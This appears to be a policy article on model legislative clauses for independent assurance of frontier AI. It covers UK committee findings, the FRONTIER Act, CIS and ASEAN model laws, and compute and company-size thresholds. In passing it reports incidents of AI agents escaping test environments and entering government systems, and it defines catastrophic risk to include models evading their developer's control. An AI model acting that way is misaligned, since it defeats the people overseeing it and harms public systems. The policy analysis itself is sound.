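# Model legislative clauses for frontier AI assurance and their adaptation by national parliaments

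## Frontier AI assurance and why parliaments are asked to legislate for it

Model legislative clauses for frontier AI assurance are statutory provisions, drafted in advance, that would require the companies building the most capable AI models to let someone independent check their safety claims. A parliament can adapt the clauses to its own constitution and existing law. Parliaments are asked to legislate because governments need to know whether an AI model is safe, and the company that built the model holds nearly all the evidence. In the United Kingdom this problem became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

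### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Statutes usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead, and includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the many businesses that only use or resell it. Most of the argument about assurance concerns the safety framework, a document in which the developer sets its own rules for identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. A typical framework names the dangerous abilities to test for, the results that should cause alarm, and the safeguards the company must then have in place.

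Assurance is evidence from someone other than the developer that the developer's safety claims are true and its safeguards are sufficient. An assessor is the person or body that supplies this evidence. People often confuse four things that an assessor or a state might do. To distinguish them, suppose a developer says that its new model refuses to help anyone break into a computer network.

An outside team can test a frontier AI model by sending it several thousand requests it should refuse, some plainly worded and some disguised, and counting how often it complies. The result applies only to the version tested, on the days of the test.

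Auditing the company requires different information, including whether staff use a version of the model without the refusals, how well the company guards the model's files against theft, who approved the release, and which test results that person had seen. Brundage and colleagues favour this wider view. They argue that risk arises from how software, hardware and management interact, and that a model can do harm even if it never goes on sale.

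Certification adds a published standard. A certifying body compares the findings with the standard and, if the developer meets it, issues a certificate that a bank or hospital can rely on without reading the audit. The developer can still sell an uncertified model. Under licensing, the developer may not release the model until a public authority gives permission, which the authority can later withdraw.

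A statutory duty of assurance can be much weaker than a licensing requirement. Parliament might require the developer to undergo an audit and publish the result, but leave the decision to release with the company. Parliament must also specify what the audit should assess. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its safety framework or the statute requires, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework, if followed, reduces the risk enough. If the framework in the example calls for fifty trial requests, the developer passes a compliance audit by running fifty, even if that is too few to reveal much about the risk.

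How far to trust a finding depends on what the assessor saw. Brundage and colleagues grade this using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice is at level one. The paper recommends that leading developers aim in the near term for level two, which gives assessors more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's word.

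### What a developer controls when assurance is voluntary

Where no law requires an assessment, the developer chooses the assessor, its access to the model, the timing and what the public can read. The company in the example could hire a team known for mild reports, give it the public version of the model rather than the internal one, let it start only four days before release, and keep a contractual right to approve the text. Readers would then learn very little from the report, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

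Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. When developers give assessors more access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper calls for standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor.

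In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the Government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models to it. Six months later, a parliamentary notice of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* recorded MPs' concern at suggestions that the institute could not get some models for testing before release. The MPs asked the next Government to name any developer that had refused and to report its reasons. Naming was about the strongest remedy available, since the developers had broken no law.

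Publication raises a similar difficulty. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the transcript of a hearing on 30 November 2026. At the hearing, Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted a lot of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne gave no details, so this remains an allegation. Companies can also have good reasons to redact, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential. But an outsider cannot tell whether a redaction protects a security secret or a reputation, and under a voluntary system no one has the authority to inspect the redacted text and decide.

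### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The committee opened its inquiry in October 2026 after a week of whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings of extreme risk, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee wrote in its report that trust in AI had also suffered because of recent incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from test environments and got into government systems. The MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with AISI and senior officials. The developers said they would not release unsafe models. The evidence also showed that each company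 applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether its models meet it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

*Guardrails for growth* (HC 689) followed on 18 November 2026. The committee found these ten gaps in the United Kingdom's framework:

1. no definition of acceptable harms or of the level of risk that should trigger action;
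2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside the company before release;
5. no duty to produce evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a developer publishes a model's files for anyone to copy;
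9. inadequate liability and routes to redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

Assurance in the strict sense concerns access, verification and evidence before release, but its effect depends on whether several of the other gaps are filled. An assessor cannot call a risk excessive until someone has set how much risk is acceptable, and an adverse report changes nothing if no authority can act on it.

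The committee praised AISI's work but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. In its view, a developer that cooperates only by choice may still withhold a new model until after its release, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when public evaluators reach a different conclusion from its own. Even if every developer gave AISI access, AISI would have no power to act if it concluded that a model was dangerous.

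The committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. The regulator could order an outside check of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training runs and tests, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

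These are closer to instructions for a drafter than to draft law. "Meaningful access" has no settled legal meaning, so a clause would have to list what the assessor may see and set a deadline for the developer to hand it over. The committee also did not expect one bill to be enough. It set targeted legislation alongside a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misuse and an international convention, and asked the Government to explain how these would fit together.

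Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It said existing law leaves people without protection or redress when AI systems violate their rights. The committee's members noted that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

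### What the Government has said

The Government does not appear to have published a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* by early December 2026. By convention it has two months to respond, so the reply is due in January 2027. It has published its answer to the human rights committee. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, that answer does not commit ministers to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI. The Government will keep the existing framework under review. Narayan (2026), the Minister for AI, similarly promised in a September letter to Byrne to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

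Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the reasoning behind this caution. Narayan was asked in April about compulsory independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, and replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. That approach makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator understands better than an AI regulator would. It works poorly when the danger arises on the developer's premises, before any customer has used the model.

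The tone changed on 30 November, when Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees, that he wanted international agreement on four principles. One of them is independent verification, meaning that outside experts should be able to check how well developers manage their risks and might even work inside the companies. He quoted a letter in which AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. The official statement that followed, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, was more modest about how to put the principle into practice. The Prime Minister "has asked" companies to be transparent and "is offering" them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The Government has therefore accepted the principle but has not yet committed to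 a law to enforce it.

### The case against legislating now

The unsettled state of the science is a strong argument against writing test methods into primary legislation, but a much weaker one against a duty to give access. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Even Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support auditing, concede that their two highest assurance levels are not yet feasible, that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and that auditing could degenerate into box-ticking. If an Act fixed today's tests, companies would keep running them long after they had stopped measuring anything, and people would be more reassured by a pass than they should be. Assessors will need access to the internal version of the model and the record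 of the release decision whichever tests they use, and the tests will probably improve faster once outsiders have that access.

Cost is harder to weigh. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), writing for the law firm Brabners in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that an AI Act would take time to draft, that people in the technology sector fear it would harm innovation, and that a single regulator might lack the specialist knowledge each industry needs. They were considering the human rights committee's proposals, which cover the whole economy. A duty limited to the few companies that train frontier models would burden far fewer people. However, their point that AI software never reaches a final version, because developers constantly update it, still applies. If every material change triggers a new assessment, as the Commons committee wants, the definition of "material" will determine much of the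 cost.

Another worry is that regulation entrenches the companies it is meant to restrain. A large developer can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a small one, and it can afford to send staff to the meetings where people write the standards. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture and of a few firms consolidating control of the market, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Sceptics may find it telling that a leading developer is now asking for rules. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes a November essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation that include auditing and independent evaluators. A threshold that exempts smaller developers meets part of the objection, but it does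 not reduce a large company's influence over the standards its auditor applies.

Supporters of a voluntary approach can point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord required no legislation, and it places at least a moral obligation on American companies that a British or Australian statute would struggle to reach. The Commons committee itself concedes that most of the most advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.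 But no Chinese developer signed, and a signatory that disagrees with its auditor over access can narrow the audit or withdraw without breaking any law. Washington shows little interest in firmer rules, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A parliament that wants the external auditor to have a right of entry will have to legislate for it.

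## The form of model clauses and the texts that exist

A search in December 2026 found no published set of clauses on frontier AI assurance written for national parliaments in general. Such a set may still exist, but for now a drafter has to assemble the clauses from texts written for other purposes. The possible sources are model laws on AI as a whole, bills prepared for the United States Congress, and statutes that California, New York and the European Union have enacted.

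A model law is a complete statute drafted for several legislatures to enact, with or without changes, whereas a model clause is a single provision. A drafter who takes one clause from a model law has to supply domestic versions of the definitions, regulator and penalties that the clause relied on.

### Where model texts come from

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has the best-established practice for drafting model laws. Delegates negotiate a text, and the Commission publishes it, often with a guide to enactment that explains what each article is for and where a legislature can safely depart from it. The guide mostly helps people who were not at the negotiations, such as a government lawyer in a small state who needs to know why an article is oddly drafted before deciding whether to cut it. More than 80 states have passed legislation based on UNCITRAL's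 1985 Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration. Arbitration suited a common text because it was an old practice and traders wanted similar rules wherever a dispute arose, whereas frontier AI assurance has no settled practice to write down.

Regional assemblies also adopt model laws. The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), made up of delegations from the parliaments of former Soviet republics, adopted a model law on AI technologies on 18 April 2025 and undertook to send it to member parliaments, according to IPA CIS's *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session* (2025). A Belarusian research institute wrote the text, according to UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025). In BelTA's *Scientist comments on CIS model AI law*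 (2025), the institute's director, Sergei Kruglikov, said his team won an open competition announced in May 2023, decided early on that a law about "artificial intelligence" in general was too vague, and went through five rounds of review. After each round, he said, the member states sent back 40 to 45 pages of comments in small print. The resulting text is likely to be acceptable to their parliaments, but it may not be very precise, since every member state had five chances to soften what it disliked.

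Advocacy groups and companies can write faster because they need nobody's agreement. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) presents the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act, which the group drafted for Congress. The Act would combine permits based on independent private audits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The group also published a section-by-section explainer and a cost estimate, and offered to help legislators adapt portions of the bill. The explainer and estimate serve many of the same purposes as a UNCITRAL guide, although the group was also campaigning for the bill.

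The model legislation that ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights published in February 2026 is an advocacy text, despite the group's name. Its members are Southeast Asian MPs who campaign on human rights, and they do not speak for their parliaments or for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Three other texts also come from outside any legislature. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has published a draft statute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, issued a model bill on liability in July 2026, and Anthropic, an AI developer, produced a draft federal bill in the autumn. Developers know which duties are practicable, but they also know which would burden their competitors more than themselves, so a parliament using a developer's draft should also seek independent advice.

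Finally, a parliament can use another country's statute as its template, such as the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Each has been through a legislature where opponents could look for weak points. Officials and courts will gradually explain what an enacted statute's words mean, which they do not do for an unenacted model bill. Bills can also be templates, though they carry less authority. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed state recognition of private bodies that would certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 is another state text to compare.

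The fullest federal text is the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues as part of the wider Great American AI Act framework, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, which was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day.

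The table covers the principal texts.

| Text | Author | Intended legislature | Status in December 2026 | Independent assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS model law on AI technologies | UIIP NAS of Belarus | CIS member parliaments | Adopted April 2025 as a recommendation | The draft mentioned testing for certification but had almost no rules on it |
| *AI & Human Rights* model legislation | ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights | Southeast Asian parliaments | Published February 2026 | Its outline lists impact assessments and an oversight body, but no outside audit |
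| Responsible AI Act | Center for AI Policy | US Congress | Published April 2025, not enacted | Yes, as a basis for permits |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues | US Congress | Introduced July 2026 and referred to committees | Yes, a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment |
| SB 53 | California legislature | California | In force since January 2026 | No audit duty; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
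| RAISE Act | New York legislature | New York | Enacted December 2025 | No audit duty |
| AI Act | European Union | Applies directly in member states | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Limited; the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model |

### What the two regional models offer on outside assessment

The two models written for several national parliaments contain little on assurance that a drafter could use. According to IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025), the purpose of the CIS law was to give the member states common terms and principles, and its developers highlighted the state support it provides for using AI in production and everyday life.

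The Russian legal scholars Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025) criticised a draft of the law in *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, while the Assembly was still considering it. The draft covered the whole life of an AI technology from research to disposal, including evaluation and testing for compliance with certification requirements, and excluded only military and defence systems. They thought this scope was probably too wide, since the draft had almost no provisions on the individual stages. A legislator could therefore find "testing" in the scope clause but nothing later about who tests, against what, or with what result.

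Tereschenko and Tokolov also objected that the draft gave researchers, developers, producers and funders a single list of duties. Read literally, it would require an investor who had only funded a research project to manage risk at every stage of the technology's life. They wanted the drafters to name the responsible party for each requirement. Several of the duties they quote match proposals by a Belarusian legal researcher, Minko, in *Государственное регулирование отношений в области искусственного интеллекта*. Minko also proposed a duty to arrange testing in advance, which she assigned separately to whoever puts an AI technology into service. That is clearer, but the operator could comply fully by doing the testing itself. Member states commented on the draft several times, so the adopted law may be tighter.

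The Southeast Asian model is closer to the EU's AI Act. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and requires fundamental-rights impact assessments before high-risk systems go into use. It would also create an independent national oversight body and protect whistleblowers. A parliament could use that body to approve assessors of frontier models, but would have to write the provisions for this itself. An impact assessment, like regulation at the point of use, could miss a danger that arises on the developer's premises.

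### The drafter's devices

Drafters of model texts have to fix some parts and leave others open, and they have a few devices for showing which are which.

Square brackets mark a local choice. UNCITRAL's arbitration law has an article on which court will help with an arbitration, and in place of a court's name it contains a bracketed instruction to the enacting state to specify one. An assurance clause could use brackets like this:

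> A developer must obtain an assessment from an approved assessor at least once every [six months] and must send the report to [name of regulator].

The bracketed regulator's name is a blank that must be filled in before the clause can work. The bracketed six months, the maximum interval between reports in the FRONTIER Act, is a default that a parliament could keep or change. A careful model text marks which brackets are blanks and which are defaults. If it brackets every number without comment, two parliaments can enact the "same" clause but impose very different duties.

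When a choice is too large for a bracket, the drafter sometimes writes the provision twice. IPA CIS's *Положение о разработке модельных законодательных актов и рекомендаций Межпарламентской Ассамблеи* (2026), the Assembly's current rules for drafting model acts, permits alternative versions where national systems differ. Each version must be headed "Variant" and numbered. One variant of an assurance clause might let the regulator appoint the assessor, while another lets the developer choose from an approved list. The choice of variant affects other parts of the text. A parliament that lets the developer choose needs strict rules on conflicts of interest, while one that lets the regulator appoint may need a way to make the developer pay for an assessor it did not want.

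Drafting notes sit beside a clause, explain its purpose and point out what else has to change if a legislature alters it. They have no legal force and normally disappear on enactment, so binding requirements should not appear only in a note. Under the CIS rules, preambles likewise can explain why a law exists but cannot contain binding provisions.

A long model law may separate a fixed core from optional parts. The Center for AI Policy invites legislators to use part or all of its bill, but a legislature that adopted the permit system without the dedicated office would need another body to run it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text dated the day before introduction, is easier to divide. Section 4 requires a yearly compliance audit, and section 5 requires an adequacy assessment from the biggest developers only. A parliament could enact the audit and leave the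 assessment for later. It could not sensibly drop the duty to publish a safety framework, because the audit and the assessment both depend on one.

Technical detail usually goes at the back of an act. The CIS rules generally put tables, charts and diagrams in annexes, with references to them in the body of the act. Commonwealth parliaments use schedules, which have the same force as the rest of the Act, and often give a minister power to amend a schedule by order. The FRONTIER Act relies on regulations instead. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would then review them at least once a year. The 180-day deadline also applies to rules for licensing assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), and to criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial. Each of these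 methods partly answers the objection that an Act would freeze today's tests in law.

Commencement clauses set when each duty begins. Requiring an assessment would be pointless before anyone had a licence to carry one out, so the FRONTIER Act ties the start of the duty to the supply of assessors. A very large developer must engage an IVO within a year of the first licence going to one with capacity to take the work, or within 90 days of first meeting the size threshold, whichever is later. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first suitable IVO then got its licence on 1 January 2028, developers already over the size threshold would have until 1 January 2029 to engage an assessor, two years after enactment.

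That provision has no backstop date. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, whether because no applicant was good enough or because the administration disliked the policy, the duty would never begin. A parliament borrowing the idea could add a date after which a public body must carry out the assessment itself.

A smaller flaw is that developers must engage a compliance auditor by the same date they must publish their framework. A developer that left both until the last day would hire someone to check its compliance with rules it had only just adopted. A gap of six months would give the first auditor some conduct to examine.

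### Why copying fails

ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights describes its draft articles as "plug-and-play clauses for national bills", but also advises legislators to tailor definitions, penalties and institutional powers to their own legal systems. The FRONTIER Act text of 22 July 2026 supports the advice to tailor. Its definitions in section 2 are numbered (1) to (22), but other provisions refer to them by letter, as "subsections" of section 2, which has no subsections.

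The letters are not random. Counting through the alphabet gives a definition that fits every time:

- (k) is the eleventh letter, and definition (11) is "frontier developer";
- (l) corresponds to (12), "frontier model";
- (o) corresponds to (15), "large frontier developer";
- (p) corresponds to (16), "material modification";
- (t) corresponds to (20), "substantial modification";
- (v) corresponds to (22), "very large frontier developer".

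Most likely, an earlier version had lettered definitions that someone renumbered without updating the references. An American court would probably recognize the mistake and read the bill as intended, particularly where the surrounding words name the term. Section 3(d), for example, mentions a "substantial modification" alongside its reference to subsection (t).

The references in section 3(f) are more dangerous. That section gives the Under Secretary power to raise the thresholds that determine who is covered, and it identifies the thresholds mainly by these letters. A foreign drafter who noticed the dead references and deleted them would damage that power. A drafter who did not notice them could do worse, because the letter "l" in "subsection (l)" looks almost exactly like the figure 1. British Acts number their subsections, so a typist in London could easily turn it into "subsection (1)".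 In the American text, definition (1) is the test for whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks and has nothing to do with computing power.

BillTrack50 (2026) lists an official print of the introduced bill dated 5 August, and the House's drafting staff may have corrected the references in the 22 July text by then. Anyone using the bill as a template should start from the official print and check every reference in it. The CIS drafting rules would help here, because they forbid a reference to a provision that itself refers the reader to another provision. Under that rule, the definition of a very large frontier developer would need rewriting, because it depends on the definition of a frontier developer, which depends on the computing threshold in another definition.

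The bill has errors in wording as well as numbering. It defines an "affiliate" as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity through an intermediary. The usual formula covers control "directly or indirectly". Taken literally, the bill's definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns outright and directly, which is a very common arrangement. The error matters because the size thresholds combine the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates.

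Other wording in the bill makes sense only in American law. The definitions refer repeatedly to "interstate or foreign commerce", over which the US Constitution gives Congress power, but the United Kingdom has no interstate commerce. The definition of artificial intelligence comes from an American statute of 2020, so a parliament that copied the reference would have to decide whether its own law should change whenever Congress amended that statute. The bill also adopts the rule-making procedure in title 5 of the United States Code, and it lets the attorneys general of individual states opt in to receive some reports. Each of these provisions connects the bill to an American institution, and a country that borrows it has to find its own equivalent or do without.

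The borrowing country may also lack the power to enact the clause. Tereschenko and Tokolov point out that some CIS states belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, which sets binding technical rules and normally decides certification questions above the national level. A model clause on certifying AI might therefore suit a CIS member outside the Union but fall outside the legislative powers of a member inside it.

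### The evidence on borrowed law

Counts of model laws and their enactment are difficult to interpret. The CIS Assembly had adopted 714 model laws and other documents by April 2025, but that figure measures only its own output. Its 2026 rules provide a way to learn more, because they require parliaments to report regularly on how they have used model acts or explain why they consider a model unsuitable. Kazakhstan, a member of the Assembly, adopted its own AI law in November 2025. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first in the Eurasian Economic Union. The law came seven months after the model law, but this does not establish that Kazakhstan's legislators used the model. Even UNCITRAL's long list of countries with arbitration laws based on its text doesn't show how well courts apply that text.

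Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003) to measure whether borrowed law works. They separated countries that had developed their formal legal order internally from those that had received it from abroad. They classed a recipient as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. The other recipients, classed as unreceptive, scored worse on an index of "legality" built from ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or repudiate contracts. How a country had received its law mattered more than whether the law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian tradition.

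This is weaker evidence for a single clause than its frequent citation might suggest. The paper covers whole legal systems, many of them brought by colonisation, and colonial rule could have damaged courts and government for reasons largely unrelated to how well the law fit. Classifying countries as receptive also required historical judgement. The mechanism is still plausible for AI assurance. A duty works if local officials, lawyers and companies understand it well enough to use it and to complain when others ignore it. A country whose regulators already approve outside experts to inspect banks has people who know how to set an assessor's terms of reference and what to do with an unwelcome report. A country without that experience would be wiser to start with a compliance audit, which requires less judgement from the assessor. It could use a commencement clause to delay the adequacy assessment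 until it has people who can do one.

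## Which developers and models are covered, at home and abroad

The scope clause of an assurance law determines who must obtain an assessment. It usually combines a computing power threshold, a company size test, a definition of the harms that count, and a connection between the developer and the country making the law. A mistake in any of these can leave a dangerous model outside the law.

### The compute threshold

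The FRONTIER Act text from the US House of Representatives defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. A data centre performing 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days.

A drafter has to make clear that the number is a total count of operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second, which is a rate. A clause that copied this wording would cover nobody, because it would apply only to a computer a million times faster than the data centre in the example.

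Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft from a campaign group, instead defines dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks independently, which are closer to what a parliament worries about. But the model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and at that stage only the developer can test it.

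The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later training or substantial modification together, so a developer can't avoid coverage by splitting the work into stages. The definition does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model may gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing power. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, but legislators removed the provision. CSIS doubts it would have worked for long, because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

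Legislation also needs a rule for models that other people modify. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) does not hold a developer responsible for a version of its model that an unaffiliated person creates. That person becomes the frontier developer of the new version if they meet the definition themselves. It is unclear whether the computing used for the original model counts toward their total. If it does, a student who spends an afternoon adjusting a downloaded frontier model could have to file a transparency report with the state. A parliament that borrows this clause should count only the modifier's own computing or set a separate threshold for it.

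The compute threshold a law sets greatly affects how many models it covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and places the heaviest duties on its developer. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These are outside estimates, so the true numbers could be higher.

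### The company-size test

The FRONTIER Act would require every developer of a frontier model to publish a report on each release and to report serious incidents. Heavier duties would depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. A large developer, which would need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit, is one that over the previous 36 months both had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer, which would also have to undergo the adequacy assessment, is one that had both revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion.

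Suppose an investor-funded laboratory has earned $30 million and spent $4 billion on AI over three years, and has trained a model with 2×10²⁶ operations. Its spending is four times the amount required for the large tier, but its revenue is $20 million too low. It therefore needs no safety framework or audit, and it can stay outside the tier by delaying its commercial launch.

The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June would treat this laboratory differently. It covers a developer of models above 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The laboratory's spending averages $1.33 billion a year, so it meets the second test if it spent the money evenly. Anthropic has an interest in the spending test, which covers competitors that have raised a lot of money but sold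 little. The spending test is still the better one for assurance, because a model's danger does not depend on its sales.

Illinois uses only revenue to decide which frontier developers count as large. Its amendment sets the threshold at $500 million in the previous calendar year, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that the Act as passed kept both that figure and the 10²⁶ compute threshold. An industrial group with revenue above $500 million that trained one frontier model would owe the full set of duties, while a laboratory with revenue below that figure would not.

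The last column of the table shows the hypothetical case where the laboratory finds a more efficient method and has only ever trained an equally capable model with 6×10²⁵ operations.

| Text | Model threshold | Company-size test | Laboratory with the 2×10²⁶ model | Laboratory with the 6×10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending, both over 36 months | Release and incident reports only | No duties |
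| Illinois Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue in the previous year | Release and incident reports only | No duties |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, or designation | None | Heaviest duties, if it offers the model in the EU | Heaviest duties, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | AI revenue or AI research spending, per year | All duties | All duties |

A rich developer can benefit from the same gap. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, so a company in the top tier could leave out an efficient new model that does not qualify as a frontier model. The company itself would still be subject to audit.

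According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover a model that cost over $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model reported to have cost only $6 million. Combining a low threshold for the model with a high one for the company would cover cheap models from developers that spend heavily, while leaving most start-ups alone.

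### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophic risk determines which harms a developer and its assessor look for. In the FRONTIER Act it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have provided help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Illinois uses the same thresholds and a similar list, but it requires "expert-level assistance" with weapons and leaves out cyber weapons.

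The words "single incident" exclude large losses that build up over many smaller incidents. Suppose a model carries out a thousand frauds on its own, each costing a different victim $2 million. The total is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the threshold, so a developer could argue that its framework need not consider them. Adding "or a series of connected incidents" would make clear that the framework must cover them.

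"Property" also leaves out some large economic losses. The FRONTIER Act excludes losses in the value of shares, and a week-long power cut could cost an economy billions in lost output while damaging very little property. According to CSIS, the EU's list of serious incidents includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to the environment and violations of fundamental rights. A parliament that wants to keep its law narrow could add infrastructure disruption without adopting the rest of the EU's list. It should also reconsider the dollar figure, since $1 billion is more than some small island states produce in a year.

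A high harm threshold is a bigger problem when the definition decides when the state may act than when it only directs an assessor's attention. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on this scale. The law firm adds that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused that much harm. A parliament can set a high threshold for emergency powers and a lower one for what an assessor must examine.

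### Moving the thresholds

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. Yet the same section requires thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. If better methods brought a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations, the Under Secretary would have to aim for a threshold that covered it but could not lower the threshold to do so.

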